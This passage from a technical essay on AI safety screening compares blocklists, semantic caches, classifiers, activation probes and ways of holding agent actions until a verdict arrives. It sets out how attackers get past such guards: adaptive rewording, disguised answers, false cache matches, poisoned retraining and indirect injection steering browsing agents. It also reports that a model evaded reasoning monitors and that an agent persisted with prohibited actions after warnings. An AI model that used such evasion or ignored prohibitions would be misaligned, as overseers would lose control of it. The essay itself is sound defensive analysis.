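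Learning automatically from attacks also gives attackers some influence over the guard. In *Rapid Poison*, Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026) show that tainted examples could make a retrained guard block innocent users or miss attacks. They also report that Anthropic uses the Rapid Response approach in its safeguards.

### Verdicts inherited from the wrong prompt

Loose matching, like text normalisation, is more dangerous in a result cache than in a blocklist. Suppose the cache contains a safe verdict for "How do I get into my own wifi without the password?" If the question about the neighbour's wifi has a similarity of 0.93 to that one and the threshold is 0.90, the cache returns the safe verdict and the question reaches the model unchecked.

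The best measurements of such errors come from semantic caches, which store a model's answers and reuse them for similar questions. Xin and Abouelseoud (2026), in *Synchronous Verified Semantic Caching*, give the example of "How do I pause my subscription" and "How do I cancel my subscription", which are highly similar but need different answers. Xin and Abouelseoud tested several similarity thresholds on about 210,000 requests. The last column of the table shows wrong answers as a share of the requests that the cache answered.

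| Requests | Threshold | Answered from the cache | Wrong answers, as a share of all requests | Wrong answers, as a share of cached answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat prompts | 0.80 | 99.7% | 11.4% | 11% |
| Chat prompts | 0.97 | 72.8% | 5.2% | 7% |
| Chat prompts | 0.99 | 36.1% | 2.7% | 7% |
| Search queries | 0.80 | 85.6% | 34.3% | 40% |
| Search queries | 0.97 | 28.1% | 4.7% | 17% |
| Search queries | 0.99 | 10.9% | 1.4% | 13% |

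Raising the threshold from 0.97 to 0.99 halved the number of chat prompts that the cache answered, but it didn't make the answers more reliable. The hit rates are much higher than a normal service should expect, because the chat data consists of groups of deliberate paraphrases. The true error rates are probably lower than the table suggests, because people who checked the pairs without seeing their labels found many labeling mistakes among the most similar ones.

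Looser matching can do worse when traffic has few real repeats. *Generative Caching for Structurally Similar Prompts and Responses* (2025) sent 10,000 prompts, none of them repeated, to GPTCache, a widely used semantic cache. Every match it found was wrong. An exact-match cache correctly found no matches.

A safety verdict is easier to reuse than an answer. Requests to pause and to cancel a subscription need different answers, for example, but both are harmless. Verdicts should therefore have a lower error rate in ordinary traffic, but attackers can look for similar prompts that need different verdicts. In tests by Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 86 percent of deliberate attempts to cause a false match made the cache answer another user's question with the response stored for the attacker's prompt. There is no obvious reason why a cache of verdicts would be safer.

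One remedy is to learn a separate threshold for each stored entry. Xin and Abouelseoud tested vCache, a system that does this. On chat prompts, it gave wrong answers to at most 0.2 percent of requests, but it answered no more than 3.6 percent from the cache.

Another remedy is to have a second model check borderline matches before the cache uses them. A small general-purpose checker helped slightly on the chat prompts but did worse on the search queries than raising the threshold. After further training on each dataset, it beat a fixed threshold on both. At the same error rate, it let the cache answer up to 6.9 percentage points more of the chat prompts. *Asynchronous Verified Semantic Caching for Tiered LLM Architectures* (2026) argues that these checks add a model call to many requests, which reduces the benefit of caching.

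This objection is stronger for a prompt screen. The checker took about 33 milliseconds per call on a small server without a graphics processor, which is between the classification times of the two Prompt Guard 2 models on faster hardware. So checking whether an old verdict still applies can take about as long as reaching a new one. Reusing a small classifier's verdict to save time makes much less sense than reusing a large model's long answer.

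Loose matching is less useful for screening than the near-duplicate hit rates in chat logs suggest. Almost all of the extra hits would be matches to prompts already judged safe, and an attack wrongly matched to one of these would get through.

The operator of a blocklist has to decide what a loose match should trigger. If it triggers an immediate refusal, wrong matches will block innocent users. Sending the prompt to the slow classifier changes nothing by itself, because a blocklist-first screen already sends every unlisted prompt there. The match is more useful if the classifier receives it as evidence, as in the Rapid Response defence that gave its guard model the five most similar attacks. The operator could also lower the classifier's threshold for loosely matched prompts or pass them to a more capable model.

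### Memory across queries

Similarity matching can also reveal an attack by grouping repeated attempts. Someone who rewords a prompt 300 times may never repeat an exact key, but the versions probably resemble each other. A classifier that checks each version separately has 300 chances to make a mistake, but if it checks them together, it may detect that someone is searching for wording that works.

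*Clustering-Based Stateful Defences Won't Prevent Iterative Jailbreaking* (Sabolić, Basani and colleagues, 2026) found that judging groups of similar queries cut the success rate of one standard iterative attack from 77 to 0 percent and of another from 80 to 9 percent. But attackers who adapted to the defence succeeded again.

The number of similar queries isn't enough to identify an attack, because harmless prompts form large groups too, such as the templates that fill much of the WildChat logs. A screen also has to judge what the users sending a group of similar queries want, and a wrong verdict could block many innocent people at once. Because an attacker can spread attempts over several accounts, the operator would have to keep some record of prompts from all accounts, at least for a while, to catch the few people testing the system.

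## How good is the slow classifier, and does it need a list in front of it?

An attack that matches nothing on the blocklist, exactly or loosely, goes to the slow classifier, so a blocklist-first screen is only as good as that classifier against such attacks. If the classifier costs almost nothing to run, putting a list in front of it saves little.

### Classifying text that the attacker wrote

Unlike PhishIntel's detector, a prompt classifier has no unforgeable domain name to check, so it has to judge what the text means and what its author probably wants. Two people can also send the same words for different reasons. A request to find a server's weak points may come from the engineer who runs it or from someone planning to break in.

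But a screen can also examine things that attackers don't write. One is the model's answer, which has to contain something useful to the attacker. Another is the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. Attackers can influence both through the prompt, so neither is as reliable as a domain name.

Attackers can, for example, get the model to disguise a harmful answer, but this often makes the answer worse. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 on difficult science questions under two jailbreaks that rely on disguise. The model's accuracy fell from 74.2 percent to 32.3 percent with one and 49 percent with the other. The gap worried the researchers because it suggests that attackers could find disguises that lower accuracy less.

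### Recall depends on the attack

A classifier's recall is the share of attacks it catches. In 2025, *SoK* tested 13 guardrail setups against nine kinds of attack on Llama 3 8B, a small model from 2024. The table shows the recall of four guardrails that check the prompt before the model sees it.

| Guardrail | Jailbreaks copied from the web | One attack spread over several messages | Average of nine attacks |
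|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard, first version | 100% | 0.5% | 40.3% |
| Llama Guard, first version | 43.7% | 3.3% | 29.6% |
| WildGuard | 96.7% | 24.3% | 64.8% |
| GuardReasoner | 99.1% | 26.0% | 72.0% |

GuardReasoner, which writes out its reasoning before it gives a verdict, had the best average of the four but was one of the slowest guardrails tested. Most of the others added no more than about half a second. Some guardrails also blocked many innocent prompts. For example, one version of SelfDefend flagged 22.1 percent of a set of harmless prompts that sound harmful.

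An attack that gets past a guardrail can still fail, because the model may refuse it. The nine attacks succeeded 23.7 percent of the time on average without a guardrail and 13.5 percent with GuardReasoner. Most of the remaining successes came from an adaptive attack that unfolds over several messages, which succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against 11 of the 13 setups.

Newer classifiers do better on some tests, but their recall still varies a lot. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026) tested models on 150 prompt injections and 150 harmless queries. With thresholds set for a 1 percent false-positive rate, three of the five larger models caught 96 to 99 percent of the attacks, and the other two caught about 80 percent. At the default threshold, one of the small models missed 89 percent of the attacks. The attacks were fixed in advance, so the results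 don't show whether the models would catch an attacker who kept adjusting the wording.

Detection rates can also vary by language. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026) describes a small guard that caught 99.9 percent of prompt injections in Russian and 88 percent in English. Its median response time was 14.3 milliseconds in one server configuration and 32.75 in another, so speed comparisons between papers aren't very reliable.

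False positives remain a problem on harder tests. Among the 18 guardrails in *TRACE* (2026), PolyGuard-8B had one of the better balances between the two kinds of error, yet it missed 9.58 percent of unsafe prompts and blocked 9.11 percent of safe ones. Few companies could accept blocking one safe prompt in 11, although benchmark prompts are probably harder to judge than ordinary ones. On the harmless prompts used to test *GuardrailAgent*, Prompt Guard flagged 0.6 percent and OpenAI's moderation service 2.2 percent.

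The safeguards around deployed models are just as uneven. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, found that they differ greatly between companies and between subjects such as biology and cybersecurity. Some held up well, while others were quick and cheap to jailbreak.

### Escalating the suspicious instead of the unknown

Large AI companies use cascades in which a lightweight classifier passes only what it flags as suspicious to a more compute-intensive one, whereas a blocklist-first screen passes everything new to the compute-intensive classifier.

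*Agentic Security* (2026) works out the effect of requiring both classifiers to flag an input. If their recalls are η₁ and η₂, their false-positive rates are φ₁ and φ₂, and their errors are independent, then

cascade recall = η₁η₂ and cascade false-positive rate = φ₁φ₂

Suppose the cheap classifier has a recall of 0.9 and a false-positive rate of 0.3, and the more expensive one has a recall of 0.85 and a false-positive rate of 0.1. The cascade then catches only 76.5 percent of attacks, but its false-positive rate falls to 3 percent. If 5 percent of inputs are harmful, 57 percent of the cascade's flags are correct, compared with 14 percent for the cheap classifier alone. Much of this benefit disappears if the two classifiers make the same mistakes, which often happens when both are prompts to the same model.

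*SilentCall* (2026) found a similar gain when monitoring the commands that AI agents run. A small classifier checked 10,007 commands in about 4 milliseconds each. It caught every malicious one but also flagged 16.35 percent of the harmless ones. When a language model reviewed the most serious alerts, the false positive rate fell to 1.73 percent, but the review took 520 milliseconds per command. A smaller reviewing model cleared two malicious commands that the classifier had flagged.

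A cascade can be less accurate than its best classifier. In *CT0* (2026), a small model screened each request in 8 milliseconds and passed only uncertain cases to a larger judge. The judge examined 129 of the 510 requests in a sample, or about a quarter. The cascade caught 93 percent of harmful requests with a false-positive rate of 15.2 percent, while the judge alone caught 96.3 percent with a rate of 14.3 percent.

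### Four versions of Anthropic's classifiers

Anthropic published its first Constitutional Classifiers in 2025. It trained them on artificial examples generated from a "constitution", a set of written rules about what Claude may and may not help with. According to Anthropic's *next generation constitutional classifiers*, the classifiers cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86 percent to 4.4 percent. But they added 23.7 percent to computing costs and made Claude refuse an additional 0.38 percent of harmless queries.

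In January 2026, Cunningham and colleagues compared four designs:

- **Separate classifiers.** One reads the prompt and another reads the answer. This is Anthropic's reconstruction of the earlier system.
- **Exchange classifier.** A single classifier checks the prompt, then reads the answer together with the prompt as the model writes it.
- **Two-stage cascade.** A small exchange classifier checks everything and sends about 10 percent of traffic to one roughly three times as large.
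- **Probe cascade.** A linear probe, which reads the model's activations, checks everything and sends about 5.5 percent of traffic to an external classifier, a separate model that reads the text.

Participants attacked each system for bounties of up to $35,000, looking for jailbreaks that would get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A jailbreak counted as "high-risk" if it got answers to more than five of the questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

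| Design | Computing cost, relative to separate classifiers | High-risk jailbreaks found | Share of production queries refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers | 100% | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe cascade | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The separate classifiers were vulnerable to attacks in which neither the prompt nor the answer looked harmful on its own. Four jailbreaks got past them on all eight questions, after an average of 27 hours' work. One got past the exchange classifier on all eight, after 100 hours. In the bounty programme, nobody found a jailbreak that got past either cascade on all eight questions. Participants spent an estimated 1,736 hours attacking the probe cascade, and the one high-risk jailbreak they found took 30 hours.

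Experts outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage cascade, with automated tools and a lot of effort. The probe cascade could therefore have a universal jailbreak even if the programme found none.

The small counts also make it hard to rank the designs by robustness. If the probe cascade were as easy to break as the two-stage one, and attempts were independent, testers would have had about a 48 percent chance of finding at most one high-risk jailbreak in 198,000 attempts. At the rate for separate classifiers, the chance would have been about 12 percent. The designs also guarded different Claude models, and the researchers changed half of the questions partway through the project.

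The savings in compute are much clearer. The probe cascade uses about a fortieth as much compute as the single exchange classifier. Anthropic estimates that the cascade would add about 1 percent to the compute needed to run Claude Opus 4.

The refusal rate of 0.05 percent is one query in 2,000. Anthropic presents this as an 87 percent drop from the first system's 0.38 percent, but probes probably explain little of that improvement. Anthropic's reconstruction of the first system refused only 0.073 percent of queries, and both intermediate designs refused slightly fewer than the probe cascade.

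### How a linear probe works

At each token, the probe multiplies the model's activations by a set of learned weights and adds up the results:

score = σ(**w** · **a** + *b*)

Here **a** is the list of activations, **w** the weights and *b* a constant, and σ is a function that converts the total into a number between 0 and 1. Cunningham and colleagues averaged the totals over 16 tokens during training and used a running average in deployment, so that one odd word wouldn't trigger the probe. Because harmful conversations often begin harmlessly, training also gave more weight to the tokens with the highest scores, which let the probe score the harmless part low.

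A probe adds little computation because it uses activations the model computes anyway. In one example, with a model of 27 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), the probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion operations per token, more than 20,000 times as many.

When the probe's score crosses a threshold, the external classifier reads the exchange, and the system combines the two scores before the final conversion to a number between 0 and 1:

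final score = 0.55 × probe + 0.45 × external classifier

Using the probe and the external classifier together worked better than using either alone on about 7,000 recorded jailbreak attempts. The probe's scores agreed less with the external classifier's than two external classifiers' scores agreed with each other, so the probe was more likely than a second external classifier to catch what the first one missed. The test included no new attacks on the probe, and Anthropic had warned in its earlier work that probes needed more testing against attackers who adapt.

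### The same classifier behind a blocklist

The table compares the compute needed to check 1,000 prompts with Anthropic's two cascades and with a blocklist-first screen, where one unit is one run of the large classifier. In this comparison, the blocklist-first screen has a hit rate of 10 percent, close to the share of exact duplicates in WildChat-4.8M, and its lookups count as zero units.

| Design | Prompts the large classifier checks | Total cost |
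|---|---|---|
| Blocklist-first screen | 900 | 900 |
| Two-stage cascade | 100 | 433 |
| Probe cascade | 55 | About 55 |

The two-stage total includes 333 units for the small classifier, which costs a third as much per prompt and has to check all 1,000. If the cheap classifier costs *c* units and the cascade escalates a share *e* of inputs, a blocklist-first screen matches its cost only when the hit rate is

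*h* = 1 − *e* − *c*

This is about 57 percent for the two-stage cascade and 94.5 percent for the probe cascade. Near-duplicate matching might approach 57 percent on some chat traffic, with the risks of loose keys. Nothing in the public chat logs comes close to 94.5 percent.

An operator could also put a result cache in front of the probe cascade. If the cascade adds 1 percent to the cost of running the model, a cache with a 10 percent hit rate would save about a tenth of that, or 0.1 percent of the cost of running the model.

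### Google's two thresholds

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google DeepMind developed probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Google has since deployed such probes in Gemini.

Their cascade uses two thresholds, τ₁ and τ₂:

- If the probe's score is τ₁ or lower, the system treats the prompt as harmless.
- If it is τ₂ or higher, the system treats the prompt as harmful.
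- If it is between the two, a language model reads the prompt and decides.

Anthropic's system sends even the most suspicious exchanges to its external classifier. Google's rule uses the probe's result when its score is very high or very low, and the language model only when the score is in between.

With Gemini 2.5 Flash as the language model, this cascade made fewer errors than Flash alone at about one fiftieth of the cost. It consulted Flash on about 8 percent of prompts. The error bars are wide, so the saving is better established than the gain in accuracy. The overall error score counts a false alarm on an ordinary prompt ten times as heavily as a missed attack, because attacks are rare and Google wants to avoid interrupting ordinary users.

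The results for separate groups of prompts are more informative about attacks. The selected probe is the one Kramár and colleagues chose for further experiments, and the simple probe averages its scores over the whole prompt.

| Test | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Selected probe | Simple linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary coding prompts flagged | 0.3% | 0.7% | 1.05% |
| Harmless security questions flagged | 14.09% | 6.71% | 11.41% |
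| Plainly worded attacks missed | 8.58% | 8.58% | 13.69% |
| Attacks inside very long prompts missed | 6.06% | 3.03% | 99.13% |
| Known jailbreaks missed | 8.74% | 2.41% | 70.48% |
| Attacks rewritten by a language model missed | 20.65% | 42.46% | 47.56% |

The simple probe missed nearly every attack in very long prompts because a short harmful passage hardly changes the average across the whole prompt. The selected probe instead uses the highest score from any short stretch of text.

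The probe did well on known jailbreaks, which a blocklist could also partly cover. But it missed attacks about five times as often when a language model had rewritten them, even though that model received no feedback from the probe. An attacker who could see which versions failed might evade it even more often. Kramár and colleagues write that their techniques "do not significantly reduce the success rate of adaptive adversarial attacks", and they cite other research arguing that such a reduction may be impossible.

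### A probe for long agent sessions

In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) report more recent results from the AI company Reflection AI. Their probe keeps a running memory of the session, so each score reflects earlier messages as well as the current token. They trained it on more than a million labelled passages, mostly from long sessions in which agents used tools.

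The probe caught 93.1 percent of harmful passages at a setting meant to flag no more than 5 percent of harmless sessions. Kimi K3, a large language model that read the text, caught 72.7 percent. This comparison favours the probe because it had specialised training, while Kimi K3 had only an instruction prompt and one attempt per passage. The probe flagged 0.56 percent of 3,217 harmless coding sessions from another source.

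It had less of an advantage on isolated requests, which are closer to what a prompt screen usually receives. At the stricter of two settings, the probe caught 67.6 percent of harmful requests and flagged 2 percent of harmless ones. Kimi K3 caught 57.6 percent of harmful requests but flagged only 0.13 percent of harmless ones. All three language models tested did better than the probe when false positives had to stay low.

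Alfano and colleagues also replayed attacks that had succeeded against Reflection's model. The probe would have reduced the success rate from 8.27 to 0.56 percent. But for 16 of the 88 harmful tasks, it failed to flag at least one successful attack. The attacker had received no feedback from the probe, which would probably perform worse against an attacker who did.

Even a probe that needs little compute can cause delay. When 64 users were active at once and the probe shared the model's graphics processors, the median wait for the first word rose from 288 to 385 milliseconds, and the server produced 4.8 percent less text. Giving the probe its own processor reduced the drop in output to 0.6 percent.

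### How much coverage a list adds

Let *b* be the share of attacks on the blocklist, *g* the share that the result cache wrongly passes as safe, and *r* the classifier's recall on the rest. The share of attacks that the whole screen catches is

*R* = *b* + (1 − *b* − *g*) × *r*

With *b* = 0.3, *g* = 0.01 and *r* = 0.9, *R* is about 0.92. The list covers 30 percent of attacks, but the screen catches only about 2 percentage points more than a classifier that catches 90 percent of all attacks on its own.

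The list contributes so little because the classifier would have caught most of the listed attacks anyway. Let *r*_b be the classifier's recall on listed attacks, and suppose it would have caught a share *r* of the attacks that the cache wrongly passed. Compared with the classifier alone, the list and cache together change coverage by

*b*(1 − *r*_b) − *g* × *r*

The blocklist improves detection only by catching listed attacks that the classifier would miss. The cache reduces detection whenever it passes an attack that the classifier would have caught.

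| Classifier's recall on listed attacks | Coverage by the classifier alone | Coverage with list and cache | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 78.0% | 92.1% | +14.1 points |
| 90% | 90.0% | 92.1% | +2.1 points |
| 97% | 92.1% | 92.1% | None |
| 99% | 92.7% | 92.1% | −0.6 points |

*SoK*'s results for jailbreaks copied from the web give a rough idea of *r*_b, since a blocklist is most likely to contain these. If 30 percent of attacks were on the list and there were no cache, the list would add about 17 points to the coverage of Llama Guard's first version, 0.3 points to GuardReasoner's and nothing to Prompt Guard's. Prompt Guard's average recall was poor, but it mainly missed attacks that a list would be unlikely to contain.

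Blocklists help more against phishing partly because the classifiers in browsers are weaker. The highest recall that Pourmohamad and colleagues reported for Chrome's on-device models was 14 percent. Adding a blocklist that covers 30 percent of attacks would raise that by about 26 percentage points.

Against an attacker who rewords every attempt, *b* is zero and the screen catches (1 − *g*) × *r*, which can't be higher than the classifier's own recall. The cache does no harm, because it passes only what the classifier would pass, if its key is exact and includes the full context, and if the classifier hasn't changed and always gives the same verdict on the same input.

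### What is left for the list

A screen whose probe takes little compute doesn't need to store safe verdicts. Reusing them provides nearly all of a cache's compute savings, but with such a probe those savings are tiny. Safe verdicts are also the only stored records that can let an attack through. A blocklist alone can't reduce coverage, though a mistaken entry would still block innocent prompts.

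The blocklist will keep blocking the exact inputs on it until somebody removes them, whereas a classifier may start to miss an attack after an update. The list helps against people who copy or resend a jailbreak, but hardly at all against anyone willing to edit it.

An operator can also add a newly discovered jailbreak to a list in minutes, whereas Sangfor's retraining process typically takes 16 to 24 hours. Cunningham and colleagues found that bugs in the software around their classifiers could act as jailbreaks. A temporary list entry could block a known example while engineers fixed the bug, provided the bug didn't bypass the list too.

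Each blocklist entry can also record who added it, when, and on what evidence. A probe produces only a score, which is little use to someone deciding an appeal or explaining a refusal to a customer.

The operator can also test the classifier by running every entry on the list through each new version. The share caught is *r*_b, and the lower it is, the more the list still adds. The attacks that the classifier misses should go into the next round of training.

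None of these uses requires the list to come before the classifier. The system can check a prompt against the list while the probe runs, and refuse if either flags it. Checking the list first avoids running the model on listed attacks, but this saves little compute if only 1 percent of prompts are attacks.

Many companies use someone else's model through an API and can't read its activations, so they can't run a probe on them. They have to rely on the provider's screening or pay for a separate classifier. But a small classifier can answer in tens of milliseconds, so putting a blocklist in front of it would save little time.

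## What should the system do while the verdict is pending?

A small classifier can judge a prompt in tens of milliseconds, which hardly anyone would notice, but more careful checks can take seconds. *GuardrailAgent*'s input check averaged 6.8 seconds. OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard* describes an internal model, Safety Reasoner, that reasons from a written policy and needs too much time and compute to check everything. While the verdict is pending, the system has to do something with the input. PhishIntel could reply "pending", but someone who asks a chatbot a question is waiting for an answer.

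An operator has four main options.

| Policy | Delay for an unknown input | Harm possible before the verdict | Where it fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold the input until the classifier has judged it | The classifier's full time | None | Images, fast classifiers, subjects where one answer could do serious damage |
| Answer, and stop midway if the verdict is bad | None for most answers | Whatever the user has already received | Chat, where people expect text at once |
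| Answer, and review afterwards | None | The whole answer | Low-stakes chat, misuse that takes many requests |
| Let the model work, but hold its actions | None for planning, some before risky actions | Any harmful step that the system doesn't hold | Agents that can pay, send messages or change files |

### How long a late verdict can still help

When the system releases an input before judging it, the verdict can prevent harm only if it comes before the harm occurs.

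For a phishing email, *U* is often long. The message may sit unread for an hour, so a check that takes 20 seconds usually finishes well before anyone clicks. Even after delivery, the mail provider can remove the message or disable its link.

For a chatbot's answer, *U* is about as long as it takes to read or copy the text. Deleting a harmful answer from the screen doesn't remove a copy someone has already saved in their notes, and a program calling the model through an API can save each word as it arrives.

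For an agent, *U* ends with the first action that nobody can undo. A draft email does no harm until the agent sends it, and a backup can restore a changed file, but a payment or a sent message may be final. Unlike a mail provider, which can't control when people click, the software around an agent controls when each action runs, so it can postpone a payment until the verdict arrives.

### Holding the input or the answer

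If the classifier runs before the model starts, the user waits for both. The system can shorten the wait by starting them together and holding the model's text until the verdict arrives. With a classifier that takes 0.5 seconds and a model that takes 0.3 seconds to produce its first word, the user waits 0.5 seconds instead of 0.8. The operator pays for some answers it then discards, but this costs little if attacks are rare.

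Images and videos suit this policy because people already expect to wait for them. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0* describes safeguards on both the request text and the resulting image, meant to keep prohibited pictures from reaching users. For image generation and its Sora 2 video model, OpenAI runs Safety Reasoner on the output step by step and blocks unsafe results in real time. Such checks can take a lot of compute, and in some recent launches safety reasoning used up to 16 percent of OpenAI's total.

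Long text answers are harder to hold. If a model takes 30 seconds to write one, checking the whole answer before showing any of it makes the user wait half a minute. A compromise is to show the text with a short delay of, say, one second. A classifier that never falls more than a second behind the model can then stop a harmful passage before anyone sees it.

### Stopping an answer midway

In July 2026, OpenAI introduced a system for GPT-5.6 that can interrupt answers. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), classifiers monitor the model's activations as it writes. If the activations suggest that harmful content may be coming, the system stops sending text to the user while a separate check examines the content. If the check confirms the harm, the system blocks the answer. Otherwise, it resumes sending text. OpenAI uses this for higher-risk cases on the two more capable GPT-5.6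 models, Sol and Terra. It kept the same arrangement for its next flagship, according to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

The pause makes false alarms less harmful. A classifier that could end an answer by itself would need a high threshold to avoid cutting off innocent users, but one that only triggers a second check can be more sensitive. Suppose it pauses 5.5 percent of answers, the share of traffic that Anthropic's probe cascade escalated, and each check takes two seconds. The delay then averages 0.11 seconds per answer, and 94.5 percent of answers aren't delayed at all.

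The user keeps whatever arrived before the pause. If the model writes 50 tokens a second and the classifier reacts half a second late, about 19 words get through, which is rarely enough to be useful. A classifier that reacts ten seconds late lets through about 375 words, which could be a complete set of short instructions.

Waiting for the answer can also improve detection. A two-tier monitor checks all GPT-5.6 conversations. A fast classifier picks out those about biology, chemistry or cybersecurity, and a slower reasoning model judges them. OpenAI measured the monitor's recall on deliberately difficult examples.

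| Subject | Recall on prompts | Recall on the model's output | Overall recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 87.7% | 89.7% | 94.8% |
| Cybersecurity | 74.9% | 79.8% | 80.6% |

If "overall" counts every conversation the monitor flagged at either the prompt or the output, then checking the output as well as the prompt raised recall by about 7 percentage points in biology and 6 in cybersecurity. In cybersecurity, the prompt check added only 0.8 points to what the output check caught alone, so its main benefit there would be catching attacks earlier. The exchange classifiers that Cunningham and colleagues tested also check both the prompt and the output.

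### Reviewing afterwards

Reviewing an answer after it has been sent can't prevent the harm from that answer, but it can interrupt a longer project. OpenAI's threat model for GPT-5.6 depends partly on such interruptions. The company expects that someone trying to make a biological weapon would need repeated help with different steps, and that serious cyberattacks take dozens to hundreds of exchanges with the model.

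Suppose an attacker needs *k* harmful answers, and each review has a probability *d* of leading to a ban before the next request. The attacker then gets all *k* answers with probability

(1 − *d*)^(*k* − 1)

With *d* = 0.8, that is 100 percent if one answer is enough, 20 percent for two answers and 4 percent for three.

The formula assumes that the reviews make independent mistakes, which is probably too optimistic. A universal jailbreak, which works on many different requests without being redesigned, may get past the reviewer every time. The UK AI Security Institute found universal jailbreaks for GPT-5.6's cybersecurity safeguards in every round of its testing, often within hours. Its testers had more information about the safeguards than a real attacker would. OpenAI worked to fix the specific jailbreaks the testers reported, but the institute expected to find similar ones.

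Late review can also be much more thorough, because no user is waiting for it. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists the stages the company uses to monitor its internal agents. They start with activation probes and a model-based reviewer, continue with an investigative agent and an automated investigation, and end with a response from human staff.

Some systems release a reply before the verdict is in but can interrupt the conversation afterward. OpenAI sometimes runs Safety Reasoner alongside a conversation, so the user gets a quick reply and the company can still intervene if the tool finds something unsafe.

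### Letting an agent work while holding its actions

An agent can do a lot of harmless work before a verdict arrives, such as comparing prices or drafting a reply. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes how Google applied this idea to the browsing agent it was then previewing. A classifier checks every page the agent sees for indirect injections while the planning model works out what to do next. If the classifier finds content intended to redirect the model, Chrome blocks actions based on that page. The check adds no delay if it finishes before the planner.

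A second model, the User Alignment Critic, checks each action that the planner proposes and rejects any that don't serve the user's stated goal. The critic receives a description of the action but not the unfiltered text of the page, so an injection can't reach it directly. After a rejection, the planner tries again, and after repeated failures it can return control to the user.

The critic can compare the action with the user's request, which the attacker did not write. This is a little like comparing a phishing page's domain with the real company's, although a request is much vaguer than a domain name. For example, if a user asks the agent to buy a cheap kettle, an injection that steers the agent to a dishonest seller might still lead to a purchase that matches the request.

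Chrome's agent also needs the user's permission before it visits certain sensitive sites, such as banks, and before it signs in with a saved password. It tries to pause before payments, messages and other consequential actions so that the user can approve or complete them.

Holding only the obviously risky actions would leave a gap, because an injected agent could also leak private information by putting it in a URL on the attacker's server and opening that page. Chrome therefore restricts model-written URLs to known public ones and checks whether a new site is relevant to the task before the agent goes there. Parker gives no detection rates for these safeguards, so it is hard to know how much each one contributes.

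OpenAI runs a different kind of monitor alongside GPT-6 Astra when the model uses tools. It checks the agent's reasoning and actions for signs that the agent is exceeding the user's instructions, for example by transferring sensitive data. If it finds a serious problem, it can pause or end the conversation. OpenAI acknowledges that harmful actions can occur before the monitor intervenes, because the agent keeps working in the meantime. For some API requests that carry no lasting conversation identifier, the monitor can raise an alert but can't pause anything automatically.

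The effect of a pause also depends on the product. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), people using ChatGPT or the coding agent Codex may be able to review the action and continue, whereas a task running through the API stops. OpenAI warns that its checks will sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including long tasks with no obvious connection to cybersecurity.

Monitors that read a model's reasoning may also become less reliable. Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) reports that in some tests, the November version of Astra evaded such monitors better than its predecessor did.

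Codex has a stricter safeguard called auto-review for certain commands that would run outside the agent's sandbox, the restricted environment where it normally works. A separate model checks each command before it runs. If the command looks unsafe, auto-review blocks it and instructs the agent not to try anything similar. In OpenAI's tests, Astra never carried out a prohibited action after such a refusal. When Astra received a warning prohibiting an action in another test, it persisted in 17.4 percent of runs at its highest reasoning setting. The rates aren't directly comparable because the tests used different tasks, but they suggest that software outside the model should enforce the hold.

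An agent that works unattended can't always get a prompt confirmation from its user. OpenAI's always-on agents, called dots, may reach a sensitive step while their owner is asleep, and the task then has to wait until morning. Frequent requests may also teach people to approve everything without reading it. It probably makes sense to reserve confirmations for actions that are hard to undo and let a model review the rest.

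### When unknown inputs arrive faster than verdicts

All four policies assume that the verdict eventually arrives. Whether it does depends on the hit rate and on how many inputs the slow classifier can handle.

Suppose that 100 inputs a second arrive at random and that one classifier handles an average of 50 a second. With a hit rate of *h*, the classifier receives λ = 100(1 − *h*) inputs a second. In the standard model of a single-server queue, where the checking times also vary randomly, the mean time that an unknown input spends waiting and being checked is

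1/(50 − λ) seconds

| Hit rate | Unknown inputs per second | Mean time for an unknown input | One in 20 takes longer than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 | 0.025 s | 0.07 s |
| 60% | 40 | 0.1 s | 0.3 s |
| 55% | 45 | 0.2 s | 0.6 s |
| 51% | 49 | 1 s | 3 s |
| 50% or less | 50 or more | Grows without limit | Grows without limit |

When the hit rate falls from 90 to 60 percent, the mean delay grows by less than a tenth of a second, but a further fall to 51 percent multiplies the delay by ten. At 40 percent, 60 unknown inputs arrive each second and the queue grows by ten a second. After an hour, the queue contains 36,000 inputs, and a new one waits 12 minutes. If every check took exactly the same time, the mean delay at a 51 percent hit rate would be about half a second instead of one second, but the queue would still grow without limit at 50 percent or below.

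A result cache can cause this problem when it loses its contents, for example after a restart or after the operator installs a new classifier. Suppose the hit rate drops to zero and then climbs steadily back to 60 percent over ten minutes. By the time it passes 50 percent, 12,500 inputs are waiting, and a new input waits more than four minutes. The queue takes about another 20 minutes to clear after the cache has recovered. The operator can avoid this by filling the new cache in advance, or by briefly relying on the old verdicts while the new classifier rechecks them.

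For chatbots, the more basic problem is that hit rates with exact keys are far below 60 percent. At 10 percent, the classifier in this example would receive 90 unknown inputs a second. To keep the mean time at 0.1 seconds, it would need to handle 100 a second, compared with 110 without a cache. The smaller Prompt Guard 2 could handle roughly 50 prompts a second on one graphics processor, taking them one at a time, so a few more processors would cover all the traffic. An operator with a classifier that small should probably buy enough capacity for every input rather than depend on the cache to keep the system stable.

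### Overload and failure

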